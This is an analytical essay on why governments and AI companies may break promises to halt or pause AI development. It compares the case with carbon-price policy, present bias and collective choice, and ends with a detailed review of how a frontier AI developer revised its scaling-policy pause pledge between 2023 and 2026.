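The theory can also predict that governments will be too strict. Suppose a government wants companies to build data centres and promises them light regulation. A data centre costs 6 to build and will earn its owner 10. Once it is running, the government orders extra safeguards that cost the owner 5. The owner would rather comply and keep 5 than close down and keep nothing, so the data centre stays open. But 5 does not cover the 6 that the owner spent on construction. If the owner had expected the order, it would not have built the data centre.

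The government is tempted to issue this order if the safeguards prevent more than 5 worth of harm. The promise was still worth making if a data centre without safeguards is better for society than no data centre.

A promise of low taxes fails in the same way, as in Fischer's example of a tax on savings. Money and Banking adds that foreign companies are most at risk, because they are easy targets for expropriation.

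Electricity companies face a similar risk from price regulation. A regulator can cut the price of electricity to the cost of running an existing power plant, as Hirth (2009) describes in *Governance under Time Inconsistency and Limited Credibility*, a master's thesis on climate policy. The plant will keep running, but its owner will never recover the cost of building it. Levine and Rickman (2003), in *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem*, find in a formal model that companies invest too little when regulators cannot commit to future prices.

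The government is tempted to relax or tighten its policy depending on what it wanted people to spend money on. If it threatened to be strict so that developers would pay for safeguards, it is tempted to relent when they haven't paid. A promise of leniency meant to get companies to build leaves it tempted to tighten once they have built.

A government that had promised both strict halts and low taxes might be tempted to break both promises once the data centres were running. A halt would waste the data centres, but a tax would not, as long as it left the owners enough to keep running them.

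The temptation to tighten is probably weaker in AI at present than in electricity. Hirth describes a model of utility prices in which the temptation is stronger when plants wear out slowly and demand rises slowly, because the government can wait a long time before it needs new investment. AI companies are still placing enormous orders, so a government that hurt the owners of existing data centres would risk losing the next ones to other countries.

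### The carbon-price precedent

Economists have studied this problem in climate policy for over twenty years. A carbon price, which is a tax on emissions or a market in permits to emit, is meant partly to make companies invest in cleaner equipment. That equipment can last for decades, so investors care what the price will be long after they build it. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2003), in *Credible carbon policy*, argue that the problem arises because governments have multiple objectives, energy investments are irreversible, and governments can go back on the taxes or permit numbers they announced.

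*Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), an Oxford working paper, argues that a high carbon tax would induce companies to invest in low-carbon technology, but that once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win an election. Companies that expect the cut don't invest. According to Hirth, the cut becomes attractive because the tax has less effect on emissions after companies have chosen their equipment, but still makes energy more expensive.

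Economists disagree, however, about which way governments will move. Hirth's model predicts a carbon tax that is too low, provided that higher taxes encourage clean investment and the government doesn't place much extra value on the revenue. According to Hirth, a later formal model by Hepburn and colleagues predicts the opposite. In that model, a government that badly needs revenue raises the tax after companies have invested, because they can no longer avoid it by choosing different equipment. Hirth disputes how that model works. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that governments are always tempted to relax a policy, even when they promised to be strict.

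*Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) is the closest match to the halt model. In it, companies refuse to invest in clean technology, hoping to force the government to loosen its rules. The paper gives the US Clean Air Act of 1970 as an example. The government repeatedly delayed the act's standards, and in 1977 Congress weakened and postponed them after industry claimed that the proposed emission standards would shut down factories. In the halt model's terms, the companies had not installed the safeguards, and K was the cost of closing the factories.

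These delays fit the theory but don't prove it. The companies may have tried hard to meet the standards and found them impossible, in which case Congress was responding to new information. Showing that time inconsistency caused the delays would require evidence that companies invested less because they expected Congress to give in.

Other delays fit the argument less well. In 2026, the EPA, the US environmental regulator, proposed delaying vehicle standards that it called unattainable. But the standards came from the previous administration, and the new one had already repealed all greenhouse gas rules for vehicles. Time inconsistency isn't needed to explain why a government with different aims drops its predecessor's policy.

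Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, separate these possibilities. They attribute uncertainty about carbon policy to strategic interaction between governments and companies, to learning about the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions, and to political volatility. Only the first is the Kydland-Prescott problem. They also point out that a firm commitment encourages investment but makes it harder to respond to new information or preferences. The same would be true of a binding promise to halt AI.

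Some proposed remedies do not require a promise. *Climate Policy without Commitment* (2010) shows that there is no time inconsistency if the government can subsidize research into clean technology today by the right amount. In the halt model, the government could likewise pay slightly more than 2 towards safeguards at the start. The developer would install them, and society would still get 7.

A fine of 3 for skipping safeguards would also work. The developer would earn 2 by skipping them and 3 by paying for them, and the government would lose nothing by collecting the fine, because a fine only transfers money. The promise in the model is hard to keep because a halt, unlike a fine, destroys something valuable.

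Both remedies require the government to prove whether the developer has done enough. Breitscheidel and Gersbach assume it can't, because a court may be unable to verify an investment even when everybody can see it. They give research and development as a clear example. A developer whose safeguards turn out to be weak can say it did its best.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When a government cuts a carbon tax, it lets down the companies that believed its promise. It still benefits from the promise it broke, because those companies' clean power plants go on reducing emissions. In the halt model, the government gives in to a developer that did not believe it, and gets no safeguards. The Clean Air Act is therefore a better guide to AI than the carbon tax. In a similar AI case, one would expect developers to be unprepared as the deadline approached and to tell the government that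 the rules would shut them down.

The number of companies also matters. Hirth counts more than 12,000 participants in the European market for emission permits. Hardly any is large enough to change the policy by refusing to invest. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and each may reasonably think the government will not want to halt its model.

Competition could help the government, though. Suppose a rival already offers a model with safeguards, so permitting an unsafeguarded one would give society only 4 more than it already has, instead of 10. With H at 7, the government would now prefer to halt the unsafeguarded model. Breitscheidel and Gersbach use competition in a related way, by taxing a company that pollutes and giving the money to a rival that doesn't. But if no developer has safeguards, the government must again choose between an unsafeguarded model and nothing.

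AI developers also bear more of the harm from their own products than most polluters do. A power company suffers almost nothing from its own emissions, whereas a disaster could ruin an AI developer. With H at 7, safeguards reduce the expected harm by 6 and cost 2, so a developer that expected to bear more than a third of the harm would install them without any promise from the government. A developer is unlikely to bear that share of the harm from the largest disasters, because no company could pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most $20 billion.

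Governments know much less about H than they do about the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Hirth treats climate damage as roughly proportional to emissions, so setting the tax slightly too low causes slightly too much damage. An advanced AI model may carry a small chance of enormous harm, and experts disagree about how small that chance is. New evidence could easily move a government's estimate of H from 12 to 7 between the promise and the decision. Permitting the model would then be a response to that evidence, but to outsiders it would look the same as giving in to temptation.

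Even a large danger may not make the promise credible when there is foreign competition. In the model, a halt prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, because a developer in another country will release something similar, halting leaves society with −H/2, and the government will permit the unsafeguarded AI model unless H is above 20 instead of 10. If a halt would prevent none of the harm, the government will never want to carry it out, however dangerous the AI model is. Climate policy has a milder form of this problem. One country's cuts don't stop others from emitting, but each tonne it avoids still reduces the damage a little.

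## Present bias as the rival explanation

The government in the halt model gives way because of what a developer did, such as skipping the safeguards or building its data centres first. Present bias is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve the developer. A halt hurts straight away, while its main benefit, avoiding a disaster, comes later and may never be visible. A government may therefore sincerely favour a halt two years away, then find it too painful when the time comes.

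This explanation has much to support it. Promises to slow AI usually concern a later sacrifice, and a present-biased planner prefers to postpone sacrifices. Present bias could also explain why a company drops an internal plan that no outsider knew about, which the Kydland-Prescott argument cannot explain.

### A pause that looks worse on the day

The standard model of present bias is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Laibson used in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) to study saving. A cost or benefit that falls now has a weight of 1. In later years, the weights are:

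βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ (delta) is the ordinary discount factor, applied once for each year of delay, and β (beta) is an extra factor applied once to everything later than now. If β is 1, the planner discounts at a constant rate, which causes no reversals. If β is below 1, the planner is present-biased. While two consecutive years are both in the future, a benefit in the later year is worth δ times the same benefit in the earlier one. When the earlier year arrives, the ratio drops to βδ.

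Suppose a pause costs a government 6 when it starts and yields 8 a year later. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1, so that there is no other discounting. A year ahead, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β reduces both:

0.7 × (8 − 6) = +1.4

On the day, the cost falls now and counts in full, while β still reduces the benefit:

0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4

The government planned the pause because it was worth 1.4, and backs out because going ahead would now lose 0.4. It has learned nothing new, and the calculation involves no one else.

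If a pause has a cost of 6, the government favours it in advance when the benefit is above 6, but carries it out only when the benefit is above about 8.6 (6 divided by 0.7). It would still carry out a pause with a benefit of 9. In the halt model, too, the government breaks only promises that are worth making but not by a wide margin. A record of governments keeping only their most valuable promises would therefore fit both explanations.

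The government still wants to pause when it backs out. Pausing today is worth −0.4, but pausing next year is worth +1.4, so it prefers to postpone. If the costs and benefits are the same next year, it will want to postpone again.

### Whether the planner sees it coming

What happens next depends on whether planners foresee their own reversals. O'Donoghue and Rabin call those who do sophisticated and those who don't naive. In one of their examples, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the person would give up 3 units of enjoyment by writing on the first Saturday, then 5, 8 and 13 on the later ones. The report is equally useful whenever the person writes it, so somebody without present bias writes it on the first Saturday.

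Now let β be one half. On the first Saturday, a naive person compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5, and decides to write the report next week. On the second, the person compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third, 8 with half of 13. The person postpones each time and ends up missing the best film.

A sophisticated person works backwards. On the second Saturday, they know they would postpone on the third, so their choice is between 5 now and half of 13 later. They write the report that day, after a delay of only one week.

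In the pause example, a naive government keeps promising to pause next year and means it every time. A sophisticated government knows that it will refuse next year as well, so it sees no value in a plan to pause unless something holds it to that plan. A year ahead, it would give up as much as 1.4 to bind itself, while a naive government would see no reason to give up anything.

O'Donoghue and Rabin treat Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some people foresee their reversals, since only people who foresee a reversal would want to restrict their own later choices. They suspect that most people foresee the problem but underestimate it. However, Ericson and Laibson (2018) point out in *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of research on choice over time, that people can favour the present without being time-inconsistent or wanting to commit themselves.

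Foresight can also make matters worse. Suppose the person has a free ticket for only one of the four films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them. A naive person plans to wait for the last film but gives in on the third Saturday. A sophisticated person knows they would give in then, so on the second Saturday they compare 5 now with half of 8 and take the 5. On the first Saturday they foresee this too, so they take the 3.

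Releasing an AI model early is like using the ticket, because the revenue comes first and any harm comes later. A company that expects to give in and release the model next quarter has less reason to hold it back this quarter.

### Can a government be present-biased?

The formula for present bias can apply to governments even though they don't have appetites. Laibson took it from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak about how much one generation cares about the next. Successive governments are similar if each counts the costs of its own term in full and gives less weight to everything afterwards. But if one government plans a pause and the next cancels it, the reversal may come from the change of government rather than a change of mind.

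A government can also behave this way without any change in who holds office. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) considers a household of two people, Constantine and Patience. Each discounts at a constant rate, and together they choose the option with the higher combined value. A benefit loses 50 percent of its value to Constantine with each period of delay, and 20 percent to Patience.

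Suppose these two are the citizens of a country that must choose in 2030 between letting an AI system go ahead, for a gain of 100, and holding it back, for a gain of 150 a year later. These are the options from the earlier discussion of impatience, and their gains have the same ratio as those Jackson and Yariv use.

| | Go ahead, seen from 2028 | Hold back, seen from 2028 | Go ahead, seen from 2030 | Hold back, seen from 2030 |
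|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 25 | 18.75 | 100 | 75 |
| Patience | 64 | 76.8 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 89 | 95.55 | 200 | 195 |

In both 2028 and 2030, Constantine wants to go ahead and Patience wants to hold back. A government that adds up their interests plans in 2028 to hold back, but in 2030 it goes ahead. In 2028, Constantine cares so little about anything two years away that Patience's preference decides the plan. By 2030 the gain is immediate, so Constantine's preference counts in full.

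Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens for some choices whenever a government maximizes a weighted sum of the interests of people who discount at different rates. It wouldn't happen if Patience lost only 10 percent a year, because the total would then favour holding back on both dates.

The reversal also depends on the government counting both citizens equally again in 2030. If it kept the weights that their interests had in 2028, it would stick to its plan. But elections restore equal weights, because an impatient voter still has one vote in 2030. The pattern can therefore arise even if nobody has a psychological failing. It could also arise inside a company because, as Jackson and Yariv note, board members differ in age and in what they have invested.

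Jackson and Yariv use extreme cases to show why the government cannot avoid the problem by adopting a single discount rate somewhere between those of its citizens. The table below gives a numerical version of their example. Each plan gives everybody the same three yearly benefits, and the columns show what three citizens think each plan is worth.

| Plan (benefit in years 1, 2 and 3) | Cares only about year 1 | Loses half per year | Doesn't discount |
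|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose first that the country has only the two extreme citizens, in the second and last columns. A government that used the average of their discount factors would value the plans as the middle citizen does and choose A over B, even though both citizens prefer B. Jackson and Yariv prove a general version of this. If people discount at different rates, a government's objective can't be time-consistent and also respect every unanimous preference, unless it follows one person's discount rate and ignores the rest. Their definition of consistency requires a ranking to stay the same when both options move further into the future. As they note, this is close to Kydland and Prescott's idea of a plan that survives later reconsideration, provided the government judges plans the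 same way at every date.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. Among the three citizens, one majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and another prefers A to C. A parliament with these preferences could approve a pause, replace it and later return to it without anyone changing their mind. The result would depend on which options came to a vote.

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which 60 people chose payments for groups of three. The researchers gave the group members different discount rates by fixing what each payment was worth to them. In one choice, an earlier payment was worth 105 to both an impatient member and a patient one, while a later payment was worth 32 to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one. Delaying both payments by one period made the earlier one worth 21 and 95, and the later one 6 and 130. The total was therefore higher for the earlier payment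 at first, but higher for the later one after the delay.

In that example, more than a third of the participants switched in this way. Over several such pairs, 75 percent showed a present bias, and only one person was consistent throughout. Nobody had to wait for any money, so the participants' own impatience can't explain the result, which came from their trying to be fair to people who disagreed.

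Real groups may do better than this, because their members can talk to each other. Denant Boemont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2016), in *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions*, found that groups in their experiment were patient and consistent, while individuals were neither. Exchanging information helped the groups reach stable decisions. Jackson and Yariv show that a government can be present-biased even if none of its citizens is, but they do not show how often real governments are present-biased.

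### What politicians choose in experiments

Researchers have rarely measured politicians' time preferences directly. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision tasks as ordinary citizens. In one task, the choice was between building a community centre in six months with a guaranteed $10 million and waiting two years for a larger budget. That budget rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million, and the researchers recorded the first amount for which each person would wait.

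*Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* reports that, on average, 211 politicians would wait for $14.31 million and 1,538 citizens for $14.63 million, with overlapping margins of error. These figures exclude people who gave inconsistent answers. The averages suggest that politicians are about as patient as everybody else, although the paper's abstract describes their time preferences as distinct. Adding an election to the question raised the politicians' average from $14.00 million to $14.65 million, which could easily be chance.

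Wanting 43 percent more money for waiting another 18 months amounts to a discount rate of about 27 percent a year, if a centre's value rises in line with its budget. This is considerable impatience, but it isn't evidence of present bias, because both dates are in the future and β in Laibson's formula would reduce both options equally, leaving the choice unchanged. If politicians think of the next six months as "now", β would matter, but a single question still couldn't separate it from ordinary impatience.

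Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, surveyed more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians over three years. The politicians chose between repairing a bridge, which would extend its life by ten years, and replacing it, which would take five years and disrupt traffic but provide a bridge that would last at least 60 years. A majority chose replacement in every year of the survey.

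After the first year, the researchers changed the wording to describe the disruption as much worse, and support for replacement fell by about 12 percentage points. The new wording also shortened the repair from four months to ten weeks, which may explain part of the fall. Politicians who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose replacement than those who thought voters focus on the long term.

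The time left until the next election made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the common view that elections make politicians short-sighted. But it comes from one kind of decision, and Canadian local politicians usually win re-election. The researchers note that indirect evidence from national budgets suggests elections do make politicians short-sighted.

These results show that many politicians will accept an immediate sacrifice for a long-term benefit, and that fewer will do so when the sacrifice is larger. A planner with no present bias would behave the same way. Detecting present bias would require asking politicians to approve a sacrifice in advance and then asking them again when it fell due, which neither study did.

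Apparent short-sightedness may also be doubt. *Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports an experiment in which citizens gave less weight to delayed policy benefits, but largely because they were uncertain about the long term. Suppose voters think there is only a 70 percent chance that the pause will yield its benefit of 8. They value it at 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, the same as the present-biased government does on the day. But they also value it at −0.4 a year ahead, so they would oppose the pause from the start, as with simple impatience, and there would be no promise to break.

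### Where the two explanations differ

Present bias and expectations-based inconsistency could both contribute to the same broken promise, but one way to tell them apart is by what the policymaker does after backing out. A present-biased government still likes the idea of pausing next year, so it is likely to set a new date. In the halt model, a government that has given way to a developer has no reason to prefer halting the same AI model a year later. It may make a new promise about the next model, because that model's developer has not yet decided whether to pay for safeguards. A new date is not conclusive evidence of present bias, though, since a government that has given up on a pause may find it less embarrassing to call it postponed.

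A commitment meant to change expectations has to be public, but a present-biased government that foresees its own reversal would benefit even from a secret commitment, which would still prevent the reversal.

A delayed start also has different effects under the two explanations. Suppose a parliament votes on a pause that will begin automatically in a year. If it is present-biased, it will vote in favour, because the pause is worth +1.4 when it is a year away. It will want to repeal the law when the pause is about to begin, so the delay helps only if repeal is difficult. In the halt model, the delay does not reduce the temptation, and it gives companies another year to build data centres.

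| | Expectations-based inconsistency | Present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Is an audience necessary? | Yes, because the promise is meant to change what others do | No, a secret plan fails in the same way |
| What triggers the reversal? | Others have made choices that they can't easily undo | The cost falls due |
| Does the maker renew the promise for a later date? | Not for the same AI model, but perhaps for the next one | Often, if the maker doesn't foresee another reversal |
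| Does it matter whether others believed the promise? | Yes: inventors who believe in patents create the temptation to cancel them, and developers who doubt a halt create the temptation to drop it | No |
| Who wants to bind the maker? | The maker, provided that others will know about it | The maker, but only if it foresees the reversal |
| Does a delayed start help? | No, and it may do harm if companies use the time to build | Yes, if the maker can't easily cancel before the start |

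## Changed circumstances as the explanation: Anthropic's pause pledge

A company that drops a promise often says that the world has changed. If it is right, that change explains its behaviour without present bias or the Kydland-Prescott argument. The company made a sensible plan and revised it when the facts turned out differently.

Anthropic's pledge to pause is a good test of this view because the company has published each version of the policy that contained the pledge. It also announced the change and gave reasons, and the person who led the rewriting has explained his thinking at length.

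### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. "Scaling" means making AI models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The policy covered only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

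Each level required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to provide those safeguards.

Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever its effective computing power had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning before the model reached the real danger point. If a model came close to the next safety level before the safeguards were ready, training would stop until they were. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

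Anthropic told governments much the same. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, it wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" its own policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

The table lists the revisions that matter most for the pledge. It draws on the change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

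| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Pledge stays; new footnote allows weaker safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
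| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Unilateral pledge goes |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't list |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | 29 April to 8 July 2026 | New thresholds and new rules on outside review; pledge doesn't return |

Anthropic repeated the basic promise until the end. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by referring to a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

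Anthropic had already been adjusting the details of its pledge. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and put ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May. That same month, it took sophisticated insiders off the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, saying the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. These may have been good technical decisions, but they show that Anthropic could change what the pledge required just as the requirement was about to apply.

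Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards in the first group and moved the strictest future ones to the second. It wrote of the latter, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It replaced the pledge with promises to publish a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

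Some conditional promises to delay remain in version 3.4. They cover models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it thinks it has lost the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to its discretion.

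A company can also hold back without having promised to. Anthropic paused training in summer 2026, after dropping the pledge. In November, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), it delayed the release of its next model to strengthen the safeguards against hacking.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that three problems had combined to make the old policy unworkable.

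The first was that Anthropic's capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies, including a large laboratory trial, finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too weak.

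It also blamed the political climate. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth.

Finally, some safeguards at the higher levels were very hard for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting AI models from theft. RAND's highest standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

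In version 3.0 itself, Anthropic put more weight on rivals. It argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

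### Karnofsky's argument that the pledge was a mistake

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he helped the AI evaluation organisation METR develop the idea of such policies. His personal defence of the change differs from the company's official one. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change is mainly about correcting design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation are not a very recent discovery.

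He recalls that in 2023 the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He lists a substantial voluntary pause under the heading "Not a core goal". In his view, none of the three aims required an ironclad promise. A company that has publicly set itself a standard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it.

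Karnofsky thinks the policy did this well when the standard was ambitious but achievable. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make it much harder for users to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This required many departments to cooperate, and he believes they would not have done so without something like the policy.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time except by halting development, possibly for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. Announcing that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although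 he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

This is a serious objection to any promise whose maker decides whether the condition for a sacrifice has been met. The larger the sacrifice, the stronger the maker's reason to decide that the condition hasn't been met. Another way to deal with the problem would be to have someone outside the company decide, but version 3.0 does this only to a limited extent, through outside reviews of some risk reports.

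There is a little evidence on how the new approach is working. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met one of its goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and compared the system's findings with those of outside participants whom it rewards for discovering such weaknesses. But Anthropic chose this goal partly because it thought the goal was achievable, and meeting it did not require a pause, so we can learn little from this about what the company will do when a goal conflicts with releasing a model.

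Karnofsky argues that the pledge was badly designed, which isn't quite the same as saying that circumstances changed. If he is right, the pledge was already a bad plan in September 2023, and Anthropic needed experience to see this. A mistake of this kind isn't time inconsistency either, since Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on mistakes.

### The escape clause

The problem of careless rivals had been foreseen. A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. METR suggested that companies write an exception into their policies for this case. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a much narrower exception than the one METR suggested. Anthropic widened it in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

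| | When the developer may relax its policy | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptably high risks, and it has tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation | Tell its staff, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless scaling will probably cause imminent global catastrophe and AI would help to defend against it | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
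| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate |

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy always contained language warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This describes the 2024 version better than the 2023 one, which made an exception for emergencies such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition doesn't resemble that. In another footnote to version 1.0, on measuring a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

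From October 2024, though, the pledge was conditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the wider clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The clause was in a footnote on page 12, so readers could easily have missed it.

Anthropic did not invoke the clause in 2026. It said the situation the clause covered had not arisen, so it rewrote the policy instead. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company had to use the clause, and doesn't think this would obviously have been wrong. But he thought staff would have struggled to work towards two incompatible plans. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic invoked the clause, and that other companies would conclude they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

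This approach has a drawback. A company using METR's clause would have had to declare that its conduct was no longer safe. Anthropic dropped the pledge without having to declare this, and it doesn't believe that its models had become that dangerous. Its new policy does require it to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

Adding an exception later would not make the pledge time-inconsistent if nobody had thought of it at the start. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had thought of this one. It had advised Anthropic on version 1.0, and it published its proposal within days. Anthropic could easily have added an exception for ordinary rivals in 2023 if it had wanted one, so it is hard to see the change as merely filling an unnoticed gap.

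### A promise its maker can rewrite

Critics of the change argue that a company that can change its commitment whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to anything. On this view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders still thought a pause was a good idea at the time, which is what Barro called discretion.

Version 1.0 did make the policy somewhat harder to change. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. But neither the Trust nor anyone else outside the company could block a revision. Anthropic also said from the start that the policy would evolve, although it expected most changes to be incremental.

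Defenders reply that the text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that the possibility of changing the text was a separate matter. But an engineer deciding in 2023 whether to take a job there cared about whether the company would actually stop, which depended on both the text and whether it could be changed.

Many people had reason to think that Anthropic's pledge would bind the company. One critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that its responsible scaling policy (RSP) tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly defended such policies as a better kind of pause in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Under them, he wrote, companies commit to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only once they can meet safety targets. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an essay from the same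 period, offered "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an alternative name.

Karnofsky accepts much of this. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he is frustrated that people came to treat any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. If he had expected this, he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version.

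Williams and Freund also criticize Anthropic for not correcting the impression, but they had already thought the company unlikely to pause. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, left the pledge in place and then used the escape clause, or dropped the pledge openly. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't carry out.

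The pledge was therefore a weak commitment, but probably not an empty one. Williams and Freund point out that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. Anthropic gave up some of that reputation when it dropped the pledge, evidently judging the loss worthwhile.

### How much of this was news

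The changed-circumstances explanation holds only if Anthropic had learned something by February 2026 that it did not expect in September 2023. Anthropic's three reasons differ in how unexpected they were.

The difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone was foreseen. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company. It hoped governments would be helping by then. Karnofsky likewise doubted in 2023 that any company could protect its models from state attackers if powerful AI arrived very soon. He thought it best to agree on the goal anyway, start working towards it, and "figure something out" if AI came quickly and no regulation followed.

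A change in the political climate is a more plausible explanation. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano, whose ideas Anthropic credited in version 1.0, also argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary action was not enough and that regulation was the most realistic answer to a large risk. But neither predicted that regulation would fail. The British government was promoting policies like Anthropic's, so a reasonable person in 2023 could have expected strong rules to follow.

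But bad news about regulation doesn't explain the timing very well. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that the news was not very recent and that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. So he had probably started before May 2025, when Anthropic reissued its policy with the public commitment still at the top. A large company may need a year to change such a policy, but during that year Anthropic was still repeating the promise while reconsidering it.

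The ambiguous thresholds are probably the most genuine surprise. Anthropic knew in 2023 that testing was difficult, and METR had warned that nobody could be sure of finding good measures, but it is plausible that the problem turned out worse than they expected. It is less clear why this should lead to a weaker pledge. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This is roughly what happened in May 2025, when ambiguity made the policy stricter and Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether they were necessary.

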